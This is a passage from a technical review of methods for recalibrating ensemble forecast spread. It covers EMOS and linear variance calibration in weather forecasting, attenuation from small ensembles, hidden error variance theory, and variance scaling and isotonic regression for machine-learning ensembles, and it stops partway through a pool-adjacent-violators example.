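The same test compared the two fitting criteria, maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS. For temperature, the 66.7% intervals covered 72.7% of outcomes with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with minimum CRPS. The maximum likelihood intervals were also 9% wider on average. For pressure, coverage was 68.1% and 65.9% respectively, both close to the target. Minimum CRPS had a very slightly better NLL on the test days for both variables, although maximum likelihood optimises NLL on the training data. The test covered only 39 days.

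Many weather researchers adopted minimum CRPS after this result. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues later traced the difference between minimum CRPS and maximum likelihood to the Gaussian assumption, in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (2018). They used six years of temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe, with about 581,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. At an Alpine site, the 90% intervals from the Gaussian likelihood fit contained too many outcomes at some lead times, and those from the CRPS fit contained too few. The errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and neither criterion could correct for that. When they used a Student's t distribution, whose tails can adapt to the data, the two criteria gave almost the same forecasts.

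They also simulated outcomes from a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. When they fitted the correct distribution, both criteria recovered the true coefficients, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less between simulations. When they fitted a Gaussian, maximum likelihood produced a larger variance than minimum CRPS to account for the extreme errors. A forecaster can fit the line both ways. If the results differ noticeably, the assumed distribution probably has the wrong tails, and changing the distribution is better than choosing the criterion that gives better coverage.

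The scores also differ in whether they penalise overestimating or underestimating the variance more. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that a Gaussian forecast with twice the true variance gets a better NLL than one with half of it, but a worse CRPS. For a true variance of 1, doubling raises the expected NLL by 0.10 and halving raises it by 0.15. The expected CRPS rises by 3.5% with doubling and 2.5% with halving. Both scores are still lowest at the true variance, so this matters only when the line cannot match the true variance everywhere. A forecaster who then compares two imperfect maps by CRPS alone will tend to prefer the overconfident one.

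### The training period

A short training period lets the coefficients follow the seasons and changes in the weather model, while a long one reduces their sampling noise. Gneiting and colleagues tried every length from 19 to 62 days for the pressure forecasts. The errors and scores improved sharply up to about 30 days, stayed roughly constant until 45, and then slowly worsened, presumably because the forecast bias changes with the season. With fewer than 30 days, the intervals were too narrow, which is typical of overfitting. The regression has eight coefficients, so its errors on a short training set are smaller than its errors on new days.

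They chose 40 days and reported their main pressure results on the same test days they had used to compare the lengths. This favours the chosen length slightly, but the scores varied so little between 30 and 45 days that this bias can hardly explain the gains.

A 40-day training period contained about 6,300 pressure observations, or about 157 per day. If their errors were all independent, they would determine a constant variance to within 2%. But pressure errors are strongly correlated across the region, and if each day counted as one independent error, the uncertainty would be 22%. The true uncertainty is somewhere in between. Estimating d is even harder, because the training days must include both small and large spreads.

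Gebetsberger and colleagues handled the seasons without a sliding window, by fitting one set of coefficients to several years of data and adding a yearly cycle to the mean. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared the sliding window with other training schemes that adapt over time.

### How much the spread adds

A close forerunner of EMOS makes it easier to isolate the value of the spread. In 2003, Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann, in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*, modelled the standard deviation of the error as a linear function of the members' standard deviation. They fitted it by maximum likelihood to a year of forecasts of the daily mean temperature at Heathrow from the European Centre's 51-member ensemble. The members' standard deviation was too small by factors of about four and two at the two shortest forecast lengths, and by a factor of about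 1.2 at longer ones.

The ensemble's spread was too small on average, but its day-to-day variation was mostly too large. Before calibration, the members' standard deviation varied by 20% to 55% of its mean, depending on the forecast length. After calibration, the predicted standard deviation varied by only 5% to 20%.

A single scaling factor cannot correct both problems, because raising the average spread also exaggerates its variation. Jewson tested this in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, using four models of the standard deviation on the same Heathrow forecasts. At the two shortest forecast lengths, forecasts that used the raw spread did worse than the usual range of temperatures for the season. Scaling the spread helped, but a constant standard deviation was still better at most forecast lengths. The line with an intercept and a slope had the best likelihood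 by a very small margin, which disappeared when Jewson fitted the models on one half of the year and tested them on the other. Jewson advised users to ignore the spread until someone could show that it improved temperature forecasts.

The test was too small to support a stronger conclusion. In the lognormal model from the previous section, where β is the standard deviation of ln σ, replacing the true variance with the best constant raises the expected NLL by exactly β². If the predictable variation is 20%, that is 0.04 per forecast. Daily score differences are so noisy that a gain of this size needs more than 200 independent days to reach twice its standard error. With 5% variation, the gain needs about 3,200 days. Jewson had about 180 days in each half of the year, and the errors on neighbouring days were correlated. Jewson could easily have missed a real benefit of this size, although it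 would have been small for most users.

### Linear variance calibration

The second method, linear variance calibration, starts from the bins. In 2007, Kolczynski, Stauffer and Haupt developed an early version in *A Simple Method for Calibrating Ensemble Variability to Represent Meteorological Model Uncertainty* for forecasts of how a toxic release spreads through the air. In an emergency, there may be time for only one run of the dispersion model, so they wanted to pass the uncertainty of the wind forecast to that run as a variance.

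The forecaster bins the spread-error pairs by spread, as before, and computes the mean spread s_k and the error variance V_k of each bin k. An ordinary least-squares line through these points then has the coefficients

d = Σ(s_k − s̄)(V_k − V̄) / Σ(s_k − s̄)²

c = V̄ − d s̄,

where s̄ and V̄ are averages over the bins. The corrected variance of a new forecast is v = c + dS², the same map as in EMOS. Linear variance calibration leaves the mean of the forecast unchanged. It also requires no assumption that the errors are Gaussian, since it uses only their variances.

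For the bins in the previous section's invented example, which used the mean squared error in place of V_k, the fitted line is v = 0.06 + 1.36S². It assigns the Heathrow forecast, with S² = 1.25, a variance of 1.76, compared with 1.90 from the table. It assigns the forecast with S² = 6.0 a variance of 8.2, whereas the table uses the top bin's 3.75.

Averaging within bins removes much of the noise that affects least squares on individual errors, but one error of ten standard deviations still raises the variance in a bin of 1,000 pairs by about 10%. The bins with the largest variances remain the noisiest, and because they usually lie at one end of the line, they strongly influence its slope.

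### Wind and dispersion forecasts

The 2007 study used 22 days of low-level wind forecasts from ten members of a US regional ensemble. The relation between spread and error variance was strong at every forecast length from 12 to 60 hours, but the line became steeper as the length increased, so a forecaster needs a separate line for each length. Although each bin held 1,000 points, all the points came from 44 ensemble runs over those 22 days, so the sample was less varied than the bin size suggests.

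In 2009, Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues extended the work to 24 days of forecasts in *Ensemble variance calibration for representing meteorological uncertainty*. For forecasts of 12 hours or longer, the line generally explained more than 94% of the variation among the bins. The calibration depended more on forecast length than on height above the ground.

A high R² for bins shows that a straight line describes the bins well, which is what a recalibration map needs. The R² can be high even when the spread predicts individual errors poorly, because averaging over a large bin removes most of their noise.

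Kolczynski and colleagues give one of the fitted lines for wind, with a slope of 0.502 and an intercept of 3.007:

v = 3.007 + 0.502S².

This line raises a spread of 2 to 4.0, leaves a spread of 6 almost unchanged, and lowers a spread of 12 to 9.0. The ensemble's spread was too small when its members agreed and too large when they disagreed strongly, so no single scaling factor could correct both. The slope is low partly because the ensemble has few members, and the intercept partly represents sources of error that do not vary between members.

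The 2009 study used the calibrated wind variances in a 24-hour dispersion forecast and compared the results with a run of the same dispersion model that used a detailed analysis of the actual weather. Adding the ensemble's uncalibrated variances improved the forecast of mean concentration over the model's default uncertainty setting, and the calibrated variances further improved most of the concentrations and patterns. A single run with calibrated variances had some advantages over running the dispersion model once for each ensemble member. However, the study tested only one case and did not compare the forecasts with measured concentrations.

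### A line or a table of bins

Fitting a line takes less data than building a table of the same accuracy. In the previous section's simple case with 10,000 independent pairs, the best table had a typical error of about 5.5% of the mean variance. A line fitted to the same pairs has a typical error of about 2%, and about 1,500 pairs are enough for it to match the table. This advantage is largest when archives are short, for example after a weather centre changes its model.

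But the comparison assumes that the true relation is linear. If it is curved, more data makes the coefficients less noisy but doesn't correct the shape, while a table can use more bins as the archive grows.

Suppose that spreads are evenly distributed between 1 and 3 and the true error variance is

V = S² + 0.3[(S² − 2)² − 1/3].

The best line is then v = S². Within the observed range, its typical error is only 4.5% of the mean variance, so the curvature would be hard to detect in a small archive. But at S² = 4, the line predicts a variance of 4.0 when the true variance is 5.1. A table would do even worse there, since its top bin would give about 3. The line is a better guess than the table beyond the data, although only an assumption supports using it there.

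Weather data often cannot show which shape of curve best relates ensemble spread to error spread. The 2007 study found that a quadratic curve might fit some of its plots better than a line. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* (Jewson, 2004) compared four shapes on the year of Heathrow forecasts, using a line for the standard deviation, the variance, or the inverse of either. All four had almost the same likelihood, but their predicted standard deviations differed visibly on individual days. A good overall score therefore does not show that the map is right for a particular spread, especially a rare one.

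Plotting the bins with the fitted line helps check the fit. With 1,000 independent pairs in each bin, the bin variances should scatter around the line by about 4.5%. If several neighbouring bins lie on the same side of the line by more than that, the line has the wrong shape.

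## Small ensembles and hidden error variance, 2010 to 2014

The line that Kolczynski and colleagues fitted to real wind forecasts had a slope of 0.502, about half the slope of 1 that a well-calibrated ensemble should give. Part of the shortfall comes from the small number of members. A variance computed from 10 or 20 members is a noisy estimate, and noise in a predictor flattens any line fitted to it, an effect called attenuation. Kolczynski's group measured this effect in simulations. Craig Bishop and Elizabeth Satterfield analyzed the same noise with Bayesian statistics, and their theory explains why a forecaster should usually keep the flattened line.

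### The simulation

In January 2010, Kolczynski and colleagues presented a simulation in which they set the true error variance themselves. For each of 100,000 cases, they drew a wind speed w from a Weibull distribution with shape parameter 1.8 and scale parameter 5. This skewed distribution approximates wind speeds near the ground. The wind speed determined the variance of the error and the variance of the distribution from which the members came (the ensemble's underlying variance). They then drew one error and M members from Gaussian distributions with the respective variances, and applied linear variance calibration.

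Kolczynski and colleagues tried six designs. Designs A and B are perfect ensembles. The ensemble's variance is three times too large in C and three times too small in D. Design E adds a constant to the ensemble's variance only, and F adds a constant to the error variance only, as observation noise would. The results below are for 20 members.

| Design | Error variance | Ensemble's underlying variance | Ideal slope | Fitted slope | Ideal intercept | Fitted intercept |
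|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1w | 0.1w | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.3w | 0.3w | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1w | 0.3w | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.3w | 0.1w | 3.00 | 2.15 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| E | 0.1w | 0.1w + 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.07 |
| F | 0.1w + 0.4 | 0.1w | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Every fitted slope was too low and every intercept too high, even for the perfect ensembles. A plot of the bins would not have shown the problem, because the line explained at least 92% of the variation among them in every design. Kolczynski and colleagues repeated the experiments with 5 to 5,000 members, and the slopes approached their ideal values only with more than 200 members, whereas weather centres typically run between ten and a hundred or so.

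### Why the slope flattens

In a perfect ensemble, the underlying variance σ² equals the error variance. If the M members are independent Gaussian draws, their sample variance S² equals σ² on average and has a sampling variance of 2σ⁴/(M − 1). The standard deviation of S² is therefore 32% of σ² with 20 members and 71% with five.

Across inputs, let σ² have mean μ and relative variance c², as before. The average of σ⁴ is then (1 + c²)μ², and the spread varies for two reasons, the real changes in σ² and the sampling noise:

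Var(S²) = c²μ² + 2(1 + c²)μ²/(M − 1).

The noise is unrelated to the error, so only the real changes contribute to the covariance between S² and e², which is c²μ². The slope of a regression is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor:

slope = 1/(1 + γ/(M − 1)), where γ = 2(1 + c²)/c².

If the ideal slope is not 1, the fitted slope is the ideal slope times this factor.

A Weibull distribution with a shape of 1.8 has c² = 0.33, so γ is about 8.0 and the factor for 20 members is 0.70. Kolczynski and colleagues used an equation of the same form but estimated γ by regression from designs A to D and F, which gave 7.87. They excluded design E because its slope did not fit the pattern, and left such cases to further research. The formula also covers E, where the added constant reduces the relative variance of the ensemble's underlying variance to 0.09. This raises γ to 24 and gives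 a slope of 0.44, close to the fitted 0.45.

Attenuation also raises the intercept, because a regression line always passes through the means of the two variables. In design A, the mean error variance is 0.44 and the slope is 0.70, so the intercept is 30% of that mean, or 0.13. In design F, the intercept is 0.52, but only 0.40 of it represents observation noise. A positive intercept alone therefore does not show that the members leave out a source of error.

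The flattening is worst where predictability varies little. If the standard deviation of σ² is 20% of its mean, γ is 52, and even a perfect ensemble has a slope of only 0.27 with 20 members and 0.49 with 50. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the slope with 20 members is 0.83. With ten members and the simulation's value of c², the slope is 0.53. Sampling noise alone could therefore produce a slope close to the 0.502 that the 2009 study found in real wind forecasts, in an ensemble of about ten members, although nobody knows the true c² for those forecasts.

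### When to correct for attenuation

A forecaster recalibrating new forecasts from the same ensemble should keep the flattened slope. Suppose a perfect 20-member ensemble has an average variance of 1.5 and today's spread is 3. Some past days with a spread of 3 had an error variance of 3, but on many others the variance was lower and the members happened to scatter widely. The flattened line allows for this mixture and predicts 1.5 + 0.70 × 1.5 = 2.55, whereas a line with the ideal slope of 1 would predict 3.

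Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues, in *Investigation of ensemble variance as a measure of true forecast variance* (2011), also found that the correction matters when a forecaster wants to judge the ensemble. Forecasters can apply the calibration without their adjustment for ensemble size, but need it to compare ensembles of different sizes fairly. Without it, a perfect ten-member ensemble with a fitted slope of 0.53 looks worse than a 50-member ensemble with an ideal slope of 0.8 and a fitted slope of 0.69.

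A map fitted for one ensemble size is also wrong for another. Suppose a forecaster fits the line to ten-member forecasts and applies it to a 50-member ensemble with the same average variance of 1.5. An ensemble variance of 3 then gives a predicted variance of 2.29 instead of 2.79, and an ensemble variance of 0.5 gives 0.97 instead of 0.64. Both predictions are too close to the average because the map allows for more noise than the larger ensemble has.

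The factor for an archive of real forecasts can be estimated from the spreads alone. If r² is the relative variance of the recorded spreads, then

1 + c² = (1 + r²)(M − 1)/(M + 1),

and the attenuation factor is c²/r². For 20 members and r² = 0.47, this gives c² = 0.33 and a factor of 0.70. Dividing the fitted slope by the factor gives the slope that a very large ensemble would have. If r² is no larger than 2/(M − 1), the spread varies no more than it would by chance. The calculation assumes independent Gaussian members, and near-duplicate members make an ensemble behave like a smaller one.

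### Hidden error variance theory

In the US Navy patent application *Estimation of Hidden Variance Distribution Parameters*, Bishop and Satterfield (2014) criticise binned plots because purely random errors in the spread can distort both ends of the plot in the same way as a systematic fault in the ensemble. Their theory treats random errors and systematic faults separately.

Bishop and Satterfield (2013), in *Hidden error variance theory. part I*, define the error variance by imagining replicate Earths. All the Earths have the same weather and use the same forecasting method, but the random errors in their observations and models differ. The error variance on a given day is the average squared forecast error over all the Earths.

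The theory assumes that the error variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution across days, a skewed distribution for positive quantities with a shape parameter α and a scale parameter β. Its mean is μ = β/(α − 1) and its relative variance is c² = 1/(α − 2). The theory also assumes that on days with a given σ², the spread follows a gamma distribution with mean σ² and relative variance 1/k. For M independent Gaussian members, k = (M − 1)/2, because the chi-squared distribution of a sample variance is a special case of the gamma. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) uses the same fact to describe what it calls the "error on the error" of a measurement. The full theory also includes minimum values for both variances and a factor a for a spread that responds too strongly or too weakly to σ². The formulas below set the minimums to 0 and a to 1.

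Bayes' theorem combines the two assumptions. As functions of σ², and without constants, the two densities are

(σ²)^−(α+1) e^(−β/σ²) for the error variance, and

(σ²)^−k e^(−kS²/σ²) for the observed spread.

Their product is (σ²)^−(α+k+1) e^(−(β+kS²)/σ²), which is another inverse-gamma distribution, with shape α + k and scale β + kS². It describes the error variances that could lie behind today's spread, and its mean is the best single estimate:

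v = (β + kS²)/(α + k − 1) = wS² + (1 − w)μ, where w = k/(α + k − 1).

The estimate is linear in S² and is a weighted average of today's spread and the long-run variance μ. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves each estimate towards the overall average. Substituting α = 2 + 1/c² and k = (M − 1)/2 gives today's spread a weight of w = 1/(1 + γ/(M − 1)), which is the attenuation factor. The flattening that Kolczynski and colleagues measured is therefore the right amount of shrinkage. Equivalently, w = (M − 1)/(M − 1 + γ), so the long-run variance has the same influence as γ extra members.

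For the Heathrow forecast, with five members and S² = 1.25, suppose that the long-run error variance is 2 and c = 0.5. Then α = 6, β = 10 and k = 2, so the estimate is (10 + 2 × 1.25)/7 = 1.79. The spread has a weight of only 0.29. With 50 members and the same spread, the weight would be 0.83 and the estimate 1.38.

### Finding the parameters in an archive

Bishop, Satterfield and Shanley (2013), in *Hidden error variance theory. part II*, list six parameters that define the full model. Two of them, the average error variance and the smallest spread, are easy to find. The others include c² and k, which describe unobserved variances.

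The method uses an archive of spread-error pairs and the known variance R of the observation noise. If R is constant, the mean and variance of σ² are

μ = mean(e²) − R

Var(σ²) = mean(e⁴)/3 − (μ + R)².

The second formula depends on the number of extreme errors. Gaussian errors with a fixed variance V have an average fourth power of 3V². If V changes from day to day, days with large variances produce more extreme errors than a single Gaussian would, and the excess measures how much V changes. With c = 0.5 and no observation noise, the kurtosis is 3.75 instead of 3.

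Dividing the covariance between S² and e² by Var(σ²) then gives a, the systematic response of the spread to the error variance. The variation in S² that this response does not explain gives k. Bishop and colleagues convert k into an effective ensemble size, 2k + 1, the number of independent random members that would produce an equally noisy spread. An ensemble with other random faults has an effective size below its actual size.

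The method relies heavily on errors being Gaussian once the variance is fixed. If every day had the same error variance but the errors followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, their kurtosis of 9 would give c² = 2, which wrongly implies that the error variance changes a lot from day to day. Fourth powers of the errors are also very noisy. The estimated line is safer because these fourth powers cancel, and the weight on the spread simplifies to the ordinary regression slope, Cov(e², S²)/Var(S²). A forecaster who only needs v can therefore fit a line without the rest of the theory.

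### Testing the theory with replicate systems

Bishop and Satterfield tested the theory by running 25,000 copies of a forecasting system for Edward Lorenz's ten-variable toy model of the atmosphere. All the copies had the same true weather but different random errors, so the average squared error across them gave the error variance at each time and place. An inverse-gamma distribution fit these variances reasonably well, but not perfectly.

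The system's variance predictions were almost exact because the researchers knew every source of its error. To imitate a real ensemble, they replaced each prediction with the sample variance of two or eight random draws. With two draws, the average error variance barely rose with the spread, and knowing the spread narrowed the range of possible error variances only slightly. With eight, the average rose much faster and the range was considerably narrower. Their published parameters imply a weight on the spread of about 0.2 with two draws and 0.6 with eight. The theoretical distributions closely resembled the simulated ones in both cases.

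They then tried to recover the parameters without the copies, using seven long runs of a single system, each with two million pairs. On average, the estimates of Var(σ²) and a were close to the values from the replicate experiment, and the effective ensemble sizes were slightly below two and eight. The minimum error variance was much harder to recover, and one run gave a negative value. They also tested the method on artificial data drawn directly from the assumed distributions, and the average over 60 recoveries was very close to the true parameters.

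These tests show that the formulas work when the assumptions hold and data is abundant. But each long run contained 200,000 forecast cycles, and a weather centre running two cycles a day would need about 274 years to collect as many. A centre has far more locations than the toy model's ten, but errors at different locations are correlated, and the parameters may differ between locations.

### Why the corrected forecast needs heavier tails

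Shrinkage gives the best estimate of the error variance, but the true value remains uncertain. In the Heathrow example, the standard deviation of the possible variances is 41% of the estimate. A forecaster who uses a Gaussian with variance 1.79 treats that estimate as exact.

Averaging a Gaussian over an inverse-gamma distribution of variances gives a Student's t distribution with 2(α + k) degrees of freedom. For M independent members, this is M + 3 + 2/c², or 16 in the example. The t distribution has the same variance as the Gaussian, but errors larger than three standard deviations occur 0.55% of the time instead of 0.27%, and errors larger than four occur about once in 1,700 forecasts instead of once in 16,000. A routine coverage check would hardly detect the difference, since 69.9% of errors fall within one standard deviation, compared with 68.3% for a Gaussian.

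Uncertainty about the variance may also explain some of the heavy tails that Gebetsberger and colleagues found in temperature errors. More members make the variance less uncertain. With 50 members, the forecast distribution in the example would have 61 degrees of freedom and be almost Gaussian. Other forecasting methods use the same structure. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026), for instance, gives the inverse of the outcome's variance a gamma distribution and obtains a Student's t forecast.

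### Tests on forecasts

In *Errors in Error Variance Prediction and Ensemble Post-Processing*, Satterfield and Bishop (2012) tested whether the mean of the variance distribution is enough for a good forecast. They built several artificial ensembles, each using more information about that distribution than the last, and compared them using rank histograms and weather roulette. A rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls below all the members, between each neighbouring pair, or above them all, and it should be flat. In weather roulette, an imaginary gambler divides a stake among the possible outcomes according to the forecast probabilities, and the score is the stake's average daily growth. The ensembles that used the full distribution of variances did best on both tests and produced a flat histogram.

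*Accounting for Varying Variances in Ensemble Post-Processing* (2014) extended the tests to operational forecasts and again found an advantage for the full distribution. The advantage was larger when the error variance changed more between days and when the raw spread was less closely related to the error variance. This agrees with the Student's t result, since both conditions leave more uncertainty about the variance.

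The average gain can still be small. In the Heathrow example, a gambler who used the t distribution against odds set by the corrected Gaussian would earn about 0.3% a day. With only two ensemble members and c = 1, the gambler would earn about 2% a day. The choice of score also matters. Satterfield and Bishop found that the roulette score was very sensitive to whether the ensemble spread followed changes in error variance, while the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probability of an event, was insensitive.

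### Shrinkage in weather centres

Weather centres use the same weighted average when they combine a short forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. The larger the forecast's error variance, the more weight the observations should get. Many centres already calculated this variance by mixing a fixed long-run estimate with the ensemble variance, which is called hybrid data assimilation. They chose the weights for the mixture by trial and error. Hidden error variance theory justified the mixture and supplied the weights.

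*Accounting for ensemble variance inaccuracy with Hybrid Ensemble 4D-VAR* (2011) reports that the theoretical weights performed as well in the US Navy's system as weights from a search that required much more computation. Satterfield and Bishop then calculated separate weights for six regions of the atmosphere, but at low resolution these only matched a single tuned set. *On the Likely Utility of Hybrid Weights Optimized for Variances* (Satterfield, Hodyss and colleagues, 2018) reports a later test in which weights calculated from one run of a system came close to the best of all plausible combinations.

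In *Empirical determination of the covariance of forecast errors*, Carrió, Bishop and Kotsuki checked the straight line in a simplified global model. They sorted two months of temperature forecasts from a 20-member ensemble into 20 bins and found that the error variance rose roughly linearly with the spread. The best fit gave a weight of 0.91 to the spread and 0.16 to the long-run variance. The weights sum to more than 1 because the spread was slightly too small on average. A weight as high as 0.91 with only 20 members suggests that the error variance differed greatly across places and days, because otherwise the fit would have shrunk much more toward the long-run variance.

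Major centres still use hybrid weights. Sardelli and Bishop (2026) note in *The hypervariational method* that operational centres often tune these weights by hand. The paper proposes an automatic method based on a long series of differences between observations and forecasts. In a synthetic test, the method found the best weight to within 0.1.

### When the best map is curved

The straight line is exact only under the theory's two assumptions. Suppose that the error variance is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, and that an ensemble has five members. The best line is v = 2 + (2/7)(S² − 2), where S² is the spread. At S² = 8 it gives 3.7, although the variance is never above 3. The correct estimate levels off just below 3. Satterfield, Hodyss and colleagues (2018), in *Observation Informed Generalized Hybrid Error Covariance Models*, therefore allowed the map to be a curve, such as a cubic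 function of the spread. In a Lorenz model, this gave considerably better estimates of the current state than the straight line did.

Outside weather forecasting, the inverse-gamma assumption has had mixed success. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* fitted the distribution to sets of variances predicted by machine-learning models and found shape parameters from 0.8 to 31. At 31, the standard deviation of the variances is only about 19% of their mean, and shrinkage should be strong. Below 2, the distribution has no finite variance, so c² is undefined. Below 1, it also has no finite mean, so there is no long-run variance to shrink towards. The actual error variances may follow a different distribution from these predicted ones.

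## Recalibrating machine-learning ensembles, 2018 to 2026

The members of a machine-learning ensemble usually differ only through small random changes in their training, and the spread of their predictions can be several times too large or too small. Since 2018, researchers have corrected this spread with recalibration maps much like the weather forecasters' lines and bins. Many of the detailed tests come from chemistry, where a model replaces a slow quantum-mechanical calculation of a molecule's energy or the forces on its atoms.

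### How members come to disagree

The simplest way to make an ensemble of neural networks is to repeat the training from different random starting weights. Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021) trained five networks this way in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*, using the same 110,000 molecules but shuffling their order each time. Engineers can also give each member different data. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so it misses about 37% of the cases and sees others more than once.

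Training ensemble members separately does not ensure that they disagree by the right amount. Each member minimises its own error, and nothing in its objective compares the spread of the predictions with the error of the ensemble mean, as Busk and colleagues point out about their own networks.

An engineer can even change an ensemble's spread while barely changing its forecast. Consider a model that predicts the average of its training outcomes. If each member trains on a random fraction f of the cases, drawn without replacement, the variance among members is (1 − f)/f times the sampling variance of the average over all cases. This ratio is 1 when each member trains on half of the cases, 1/4 when each trains on 80%, and 4 when each trains on 20%. A large ensemble predicts almost the same mean in all three designs, so its error is almost the same too.

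### One factor for every input

For the single-factor map v = aS², the average NLL over the calibration set is

½[ln(2πa) + mean(ln S²) + mean(e²/S²)/a],

which is lowest at a = mean(e²/S²). Levi and colleagues proposed single-factor scaling for neural networks in 2019, and chemists were using this solution by the same year. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Well-calibrated regression uncertainty in medical imaging with deep learning*, applied it to networks that analyse medical images. They created the members by switching off random parts of a single network.

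One factor needs little data, and it never changes which of two inputs has the larger predicted variance.

An engineer can also apply the factor to the members by multiplying each member's distance from the ensemble mean by √a. Any later calculation that uses the rescaled members then reflects the corrected spread. Imbalzano, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) did this with four networks that predict the energy of water in *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling*. They simulated ice in contact with liquid water, obtained a melting temperature for each network, and reported 290 K with an uncertainty of 5 K.

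### Small ensembles inflate the factor

The average of e²/S² is too high when the ensemble is small. Suppose that the ensemble is perfect, so the outcome and the M members are independent Gaussian draws with variance σ². The squared error averages (1 + 1/M)σ². But the average of 1/S² is larger than 1/σ², because spreads that happen to be tiny have enormous inverses. For Gaussian members it equals (M − 1)/(M − 3) divided by σ². The error is independent of the spread here, so

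mean(e²/S²) = (1 + 1/M)(M − 1)/(M − 3).

| Members | Correct factor for the error variance | Average of e²/S² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

With five members, the corrected variance is on average twice the squared error. With three members or fewer, the mean of e²/S² is infinite. The stricter version of the average calibration test cannot detect this overestimate, because it checks whether the mean of e²/v is 1, and the factor makes that mean exactly 1 on the calibration set. Comparing the mean of v with the mean of e² does detect it.

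Imbalzano and colleagues derived a correction:

α² = mean(e²/S²) × (M − 3)/(M − 1) − 1/M.

α² is the variance of the outcome's distribution divided by the variance of the members' distribution. For a perfect five-member ensemble, α² is 2.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1, as it should be. The error variance of the ensemble mean is the spread multiplied by (α² + 1/M), a factor of 1.2 in this case.

Imbalzano and colleagues checked the formula on subsets drawn from 16 networks trained on water. The uncorrected factor was far too high for small subsets, but the corrected factor was within 10% of its large-ensemble value with only four members. The correction is exact only for Gaussian members, and they recommend using at least six members where possible if later calculations combine them nonlinearly. Using at least six also helps because, with five or fewer, e²/S² has infinite variance even when everything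 is Gaussian, so a few cases in which the members happen to agree can dominate the average.

The correction fixes the average size of the variance but does not make the five-member spread less noisy. The uncorrected factor of 2.4 gives the best expected NLL of any single factor because it reduces the penalty when the spread is very small by chance, but that NLL is still 0.21 higher than with the true variance. With the best constant variance, the expected NLL is β² higher than with the true variance in the lognormal model from the weather sections, where β measures how much predictability varies. A scaled five-member spread is therefore better than a constant only if β is above 0.46. With ten members, the threshold is 0.26.

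This noise may help explain why most of the recalibrated ensembles in one study did worse than a constant variance. In *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, Kellner and Ceriotti (2024) tested ensembles of five separately trained networks on ten standard regression datasets. They rescaled the NLL so that a constant variance scores 0 and a variance equal to every squared error scores 100. Without recalibration, nine of the ten scores lay between −283 and −4,120. Recalibrating with a single factor raised eight of those nine to between −52 and −14, which was a large improvement but still worse than predicting a constant variance.

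### Lines and power laws

A line with an intercept can shrink a noisy spread towards the average, which a single factor cannot do. The materials scientists Palmer, Du and colleagues fitted such a line to bootstrap ensembles in *Calibration after bootstrap for accurate uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2022). Their map is

√v = c + dS,

where S is the standard deviation of the members. Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann had used the same form for temperatures at Heathrow, and EMOS uses a line for the variance instead.

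Palmer, Du and colleagues obtained the calibration pairs by cross-validation. They trained a bootstrap ensemble on part of the data and recorded its spread and error on the rest. They repeated this with different splits so that they could use all the data for both training and calibration. They then chose c and d by maximum likelihood.

In *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, Pernot (2023) re-examined the results for two collections of materials, with 2,040 and 3,836 cases. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees. Before calibration, the predicted standard deviations differed from the typical errors in groups of similar cases by roughly 30% in the first collection and 25% in the second. After linear calibration, the differences were about 6% and 7% once Pernot had allowed for sampling noise, and they were still statistically significant.

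*Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (2025) uses a power law, setting the corrected standard deviation to aS^b, where S is the ensemble spread. An exponent below 1 reduces the ratio between large and small spreads. A power law predicts no error when the members agree perfectly, unlike a line with a positive intercept.

### A factor for each bin

In *Calibration of a regression network based on the predictive variance with applications to medical images*, Frenkel and Goldberger (2023) sorted the calibration cases by predicted variance, divided them into 15 equal bins and gave each bin its own factor. In a maximum-likelihood version, a bin's factor is the average of e²/S² within it. The method did better than a single factor on binned calibration scores.

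Bin-wise scaling multiplies each spread by its bin's factor, so forecasts in the same bin can still have different variances. In the invented example with 12 pairs and three bins, the factors are 1.33, 1.54 and 1.52, assuming the ensemble is large enough for its sampling noise not to matter. In the bin with factor 1.54, a spread of 1.25 becomes 1.92 and a spread of 1.45 becomes 2.23. The weather forecasters' lookup table gives 1.90 for both.

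The corrected variance can jump at the edge of a bin, sometimes falling as the original spread rises. If the boundary between the second and third bins is at 1.65, a spread just below it becomes 2.54 and a spread just above it becomes 2.51. Such reversals are common with noisy factors and many bins, and they change the ranking of the predictions.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression prevents these reversals. It finds the best map that never decreases, without assuming a line or other specific shape, and the fit determines the bins. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon had used it in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) to correct coverage over all inputs together. Busk and colleagues instead fitted it to squared errors, which gives a map from predicted variance to error variance.

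The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Sort the calibration cases by spread, and suppose that their squared errors are 1, 4, 2 and 9. Then:

1. Start with 1. The next value, 4, is larger, so keep both.
2. The next value, 2, is smaller than 4. Replace both with their average, 3, which gives 1, 3, 3.
3. Check backwards. The average of 3 is still larger than 1, so no more pooling is necessary.
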